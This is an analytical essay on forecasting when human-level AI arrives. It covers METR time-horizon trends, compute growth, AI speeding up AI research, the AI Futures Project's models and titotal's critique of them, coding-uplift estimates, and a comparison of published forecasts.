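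The effect of a slowdown in compute growth depends on how much of the progress relies on compute. Suppose training compute has been growing fivefold a year and grows only twofold a year from January 2027. On a logarithmic scale, that is 43% of the old pace. If all progress on the time horizon slows in proportion, the doubling time lengthens from 131 days to 304. If only half of the progress depends on compute, the doubling time lengthens to 183 days.

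The case for the first assumption is that researchers need computing to test new methods, and that many of the best methods yield gains only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found. The case for the second is that people can still have good ideas with a fixed supply of chips. Data and training methods might also keep improving, although Lifland, who co-wrote the AI Futures forecasts, expects a shortage of data to delay progress a little. The group assumes in its model that data improves in proportion to algorithms.

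Investors could keep the growth going for longer. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat big technology companies' spending as an implicit forecast in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were putting more than $300 billion a year into AI infrastructure. But the companies that spend the most also make some of the boldest predictions, so their spending doesn't independently confirm those predictions. They may also be spending for fear of falling behind a rival.

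A model that can do a month's work isn't much use if running it costs more than a person's salary. METR's horizon has no cost limit. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025) adds one by requiring the AI to finish as quickly as a typical human in the same job, using no more than its share of the available computing. If the first successes are expensive, AI will meet this standard later than METR's. But developers can often train a cheaper model to imitate an expensive one, so the delay may be short.

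### Will AI speed up its own development?

If AI systems make AI research faster, progress could speed up even while the other inputs slow down. The table below shows how a forecaster might combine the two effects. Every row starts at 12 hours in February 2026 and doubles every 131 days until January 2027, when the changes begin.

| Change from January 2027 | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
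|---|---|---|
| None | Jun 2027 | Mar 2031 |
| Compute growth falls to twofold, half of progress depends on it | Aug 2027 | Dec 2032 |
| Compute growth falls to twofold, all progress depends on it | Jan 2028 | Nov 2036 |
| AI doubles the pace of progress | Mar 2027 | Feb 2029 |
| AI doubles the pace, compute growth falls, all progress depends on it | Jul 2027 | Dec 2031 |

A doubled pace and a sharp slowdown in compute nearly cancel out, leaving the dates close to the original trend. That would be a coincidence, but a forecast that extends the straight line effectively assumes something like it.

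METR reported a roughly doubled pace at Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up research but thought it "hard to say exactly how much". He said the evidence Anthropic had redacted was proprietary and could have helped competitors. Some critics doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Even Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and finds the situation alarming, wants much more concrete evidence.

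Other evidence about the size of the effect varies enormously, and much of it comes from the companies themselves. The AI Futures Project collected several estimates of coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it:

- Anthropic's employees, in an internal survey in April 2026, gave estimates with a geometric mean of 4.
- METR's experiment found 1.04 to 1.2. METR thinks this is too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part and risk working without it.
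- Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, privately estimated 1.7 for all labour in AI research, which includes work other than coding.

When AI speeds up coding, research speeds up by less. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it twice as fast, the whole job takes three quarters as long, so research speeds up by only a third. Some of the remaining time is spent waiting for experiments to finish, which faster coding doesn't shorten.

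The other laboratories also report some feedback. The pseudonymous blog post *2027*, by The Random Archivist, quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI). It also reports that OpenAI rated one of its models "High" for self-improvement in November. These are companies' descriptions of their own work, and neither includes a rate that could be used in a forecasting model.

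Forecasters can also count the speed-up from AI twice. Programmers have used AI for years, so METR's past trend already includes some of the benefit. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a sceptical forum post, made this objection in 2025. The AI Futures Project later found a version of the mistake in its own code. Its model had treated today's rate of progress as if people had achieved it without AI, then added AI's help on top. That assumption would have made the forecast dates too early as AI became more useful, so the project changed it in August 2026.

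### How the AI Futures model gets a date

The AI Futures model combines a trend, a target and feedback in one calculation. The version that relies on time horizons works roughly like this:

1. Effective compute (computing times algorithmic efficiency) grows each year.
2. Each doubling of the time horizon takes a certain amount of growth in effective compute. The amount changes by a factor d from one doubling to the next.
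3. As AI improves, it speeds up research, so effective compute grows faster.
4. The model stops when the horizon reaches a level that the forecaster has chosen to represent the target.
5. The program repeats the calculation many times with different values, which gives a range of dates.

The original target was a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. Lifland thought this would require an 80% horizon of ten years, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. Those two horizons are more than six doublings apart, which is over two years at 131 days per doubling.

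The AI Futures Project now forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026 the project lowered the 80% time horizon it requires for an Automated Coder from three years to one. If the horizon doubles every four to four and a half months, as the project assumes, this change alone brings the forecast date forward by more than six months.

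The value of d matters most. If d is 1, the horizon grows exponentially with effective compute. If d is below 1, each doubling is easier than the last and the horizon becomes infinite on a particular date. Leaving out feedback and assuming steady growth in effective compute, that date is t/(1 − d) away, where t is the time the first doubling takes. With a first doubling of five months, small changes in d have a huge effect:

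| d | Time until the horizon is infinite |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4.2 years |
| 0.92 | 5.2 years |
| 0.95 | 8.3 years |
| 0.98 | 21 years |
| 1 | never |

METR likewise says that changing d in the full model can move the predicted date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data to show which value is right.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a critique of the original model in June 2025. The most striking objection was that the starting horizon doesn't appear in the formula t/(1 − d), so an AI that could do only 15-nanosecond tasks would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could do 15-minute tasks. On this view, anyone who accepts the curve has already accepted a date.

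*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* replies that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the doubling time, because if doublings get easier as AI improves, they must have been harder when AI was worse. Going back from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds is about 36 doublings. If each doubling takes 90% as long as the one before (d = 0.9), the doubling time at 15 nanoseconds would be around 18 years instead of five months, and the horizon would become infinite in about 180 years. The reply is right on this point, but it doesn't explain why d should be 0.9.

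The AI Futures Project gives two reasons to expect d to be below 1. The first is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, because METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of computing, the horizon has to grow faster than exponentially at some point. Lifland supports this by imagining a human coder who works 100 times as fast as an ordinary one, and so can make 100 attempts at an enormous task in the time the ordinary coder makes one. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. This assumes the attempts are independent and the coder can tell which one worked.

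The other reason is that very long tasks mostly require the same few skills, such as planning, breaking a problem into parts and noticing mistakes. Extending the length of tasks an AI can do from one minute to two may require new specialised knowledge, but extending it from 1,000 years to 2,000 probably requires little that is new.

Both arguments are plausible, but they concern where the curve ends up and give almost no evidence about whether it bends at a horizon of days, months or centuries. Lifland tried to check this by estimating how hard different doublings would be, without looking at what his estimates implied for the model. He concluded that the model's curve was too steep at short horizons compared with long ones, and guessed that the bend would become substantial between weeks and months. He kept the simple formula, with a median d of 0.92, because he found no better one that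 was comparably simple.

Titotal also found a bug in how the program calculated AI's effect on the speed of research. AI was supposed to make research 1.1 times as fast at the start of the forecast and 8.5 times as fast at the end. For the halfway point, the program used the geometric mean of those numbers, 3.06. Lifland had meant it to take the geometric mean of only the extra speed, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add one, which gives 1.87. The mistake greatly overstated how much AI would speed up research in the middle of the forecast, and it implied that AI had slowed research down a few years before the forecast began.

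Fixing that bug delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. After all the corrections and improvements, including some suggested by another critic, Peter Johnson, Lifland's median in the time-horizon version moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The group paid both critics $500 and described revisions of this size as normal. They may be, but a reader in April 2025 could not have known that the date would move by more than two years without new data about AI.

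### Three methods, one set of forecasters

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project saw the time horizon as a weak basis for its dates. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or even whether any finite horizon does. The group now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift and also uses AI companies' revenue.

The simplest uplift forecast needs three numbers. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20, and the doubling time of the extra speed (uplift minus one) at five months. The extra speed must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. A forecast starting in August 2026 therefore gives a date of about May 2028. If current uplift is 4, as Anthropic's employees reported, the date is September 2027. If it is 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers something like a lower bound, the date is around April 2030.

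The doubling time is also uncertain. It relies partly on Anthropic's surveys, in which the estimated uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. If those figures are taken literally, the extra speed doubled every two months. But the first is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean. The AI Futures Project also thinks the second survey concerned an unusually good model, so it adjusted the doubling time to three and a half months. Kokotajlo chose five months in deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower.

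All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which the group found encouraging. I give this agreement little weight because the same people chose the inputs. The group acknowledges in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* that it may have been "subconsciously biased" towards its existing views, although its members mostly tried not to look at the results before choosing inputs. Lifland did look at the simple uplift model's results before choosing his values for it.

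### Is a flawed trend better than nothing?

Titotal's broader complaint was that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model that lacks strong theory or tested predictions. The AI Futures Project replied that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that vibes plus a model are better than vibes alone. Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about AI, and ignoring the question amounts to assuming that human-level AI is far away. The group agrees with titotal that many curves fit the past data.

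*Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* objects more strongly to the trend itself, arguing that people rely on straight lines because nobody has a good theory of how deep learning works, and that METR's line had few data points. Even taken at face value, the original line put a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. Inventing an important new idea may take as long as a doctoral thesis, and extending the line to tasks of that length would put human-level AI between about 2030 and 2040. To get an earlier date, a forecaster has to assume that AI will speed up research. That may be true, but it is a claim about how research works, not an extrapolation of the trend.

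The post's logic still seems right, but it also suggested that progress had been slowing, and a note added in 2026 reads, "It looks like I was wrong!" A trend can evidently be useful for a year or two even if no one understands its cause. But without a theory, no one can tell from the trend when it will stop, or whether the tasks on the chart are the ones that matter.

Titotal recommended plans that would work however AI turns out. *The practical value of flawed models* doubts that such plans exist in AI governance, or that they would be much good if they did. It also argues that being unprepared for an early arrival could be worse than preparing too soon. This is a reason to take early dates seriously even if their probability is modest, but it doesn't make them more likely.

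### Current forecasts and what they predict

Published dates for human-level AI differ by decades, partly because they refer to different events:

| Forecaster | Made in | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median of mid-2028 |
| Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Automated Coder, if progress is as fast as technically feasible | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
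| Zvi | November 2026 | AI that can fully automate AI research | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Metaculus, a forecasting website | Early 2026 | AGI by the site's own criteria | Median of about 2033 |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 50% chance by 2047 |
| Same survey | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 50% chance by 2116 |

The forecast in Halstead's row is conditional. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if only technical limits held AI back, so its dates are too early as predictions of the actual future if governments or companies deliberately slow down. Halstead's model gave 70% and nearly 90% for the same two dates, but he lowered both because the model seemed too confident.

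The Metaculus and survey figures come from Sarma and colleagues. They point out that a forecasting site needs criteria that someone can check, which tends to make the target narrower and the date earlier. The survey's targets, by contrast, are vague. Its two questions sound similar, but their answers are 69 years apart. The review defines the first question's target inconsistently, in one place as outperforming people at every task and in another as doing most professions as well as a typical person. Language models drafted most of the review's text, with researchers directing and checking it, so readers may want to watch for similar slips.

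The survey is also old. The researchers answered it in 2023, before the first reasoning models, though Sarma and colleagues call it the most recent large one. A year earlier, the median forecast for when machines would outperform people had been 2060.

Experts disagree even about well-defined events. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of AI experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem (one of a famous set of very hard mathematics problems) by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. The experts are unlikely to have defined the event differently, so they must have different views of how AI will progress.

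Surveys, forecasting sites and models based on computing have all moved towards earlier dates, which Sarma and colleagues find somewhat encouraging. But the people in all three groups watched the same AI systems come out, and many read one another's forecasts. Their agreement on the direction mostly shows that AI improved faster than they had expected.

Close collaborators can also disagree. Kokotajlo and Lifland share a model and much of their evidence, yet a reader pointed out in August 2026 that their forecasts for AI matching the best human experts hadn't converged. Lifland found this "somewhat concerning". By November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Kokotajlo expected an intelligence explosion in 2027, according to Mother Jones. Zvi thought earlier dates were justified but worried that some people were overreacting, because they could have made much of the adjustment months before.

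Sarma and colleagues also distinguish when AI first gains an ability from when that ability is widely used and when it measurably affects the economy. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first factories switched to electricity. AI could spread much faster because companies deliver it over the internet, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its release. Still, a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.
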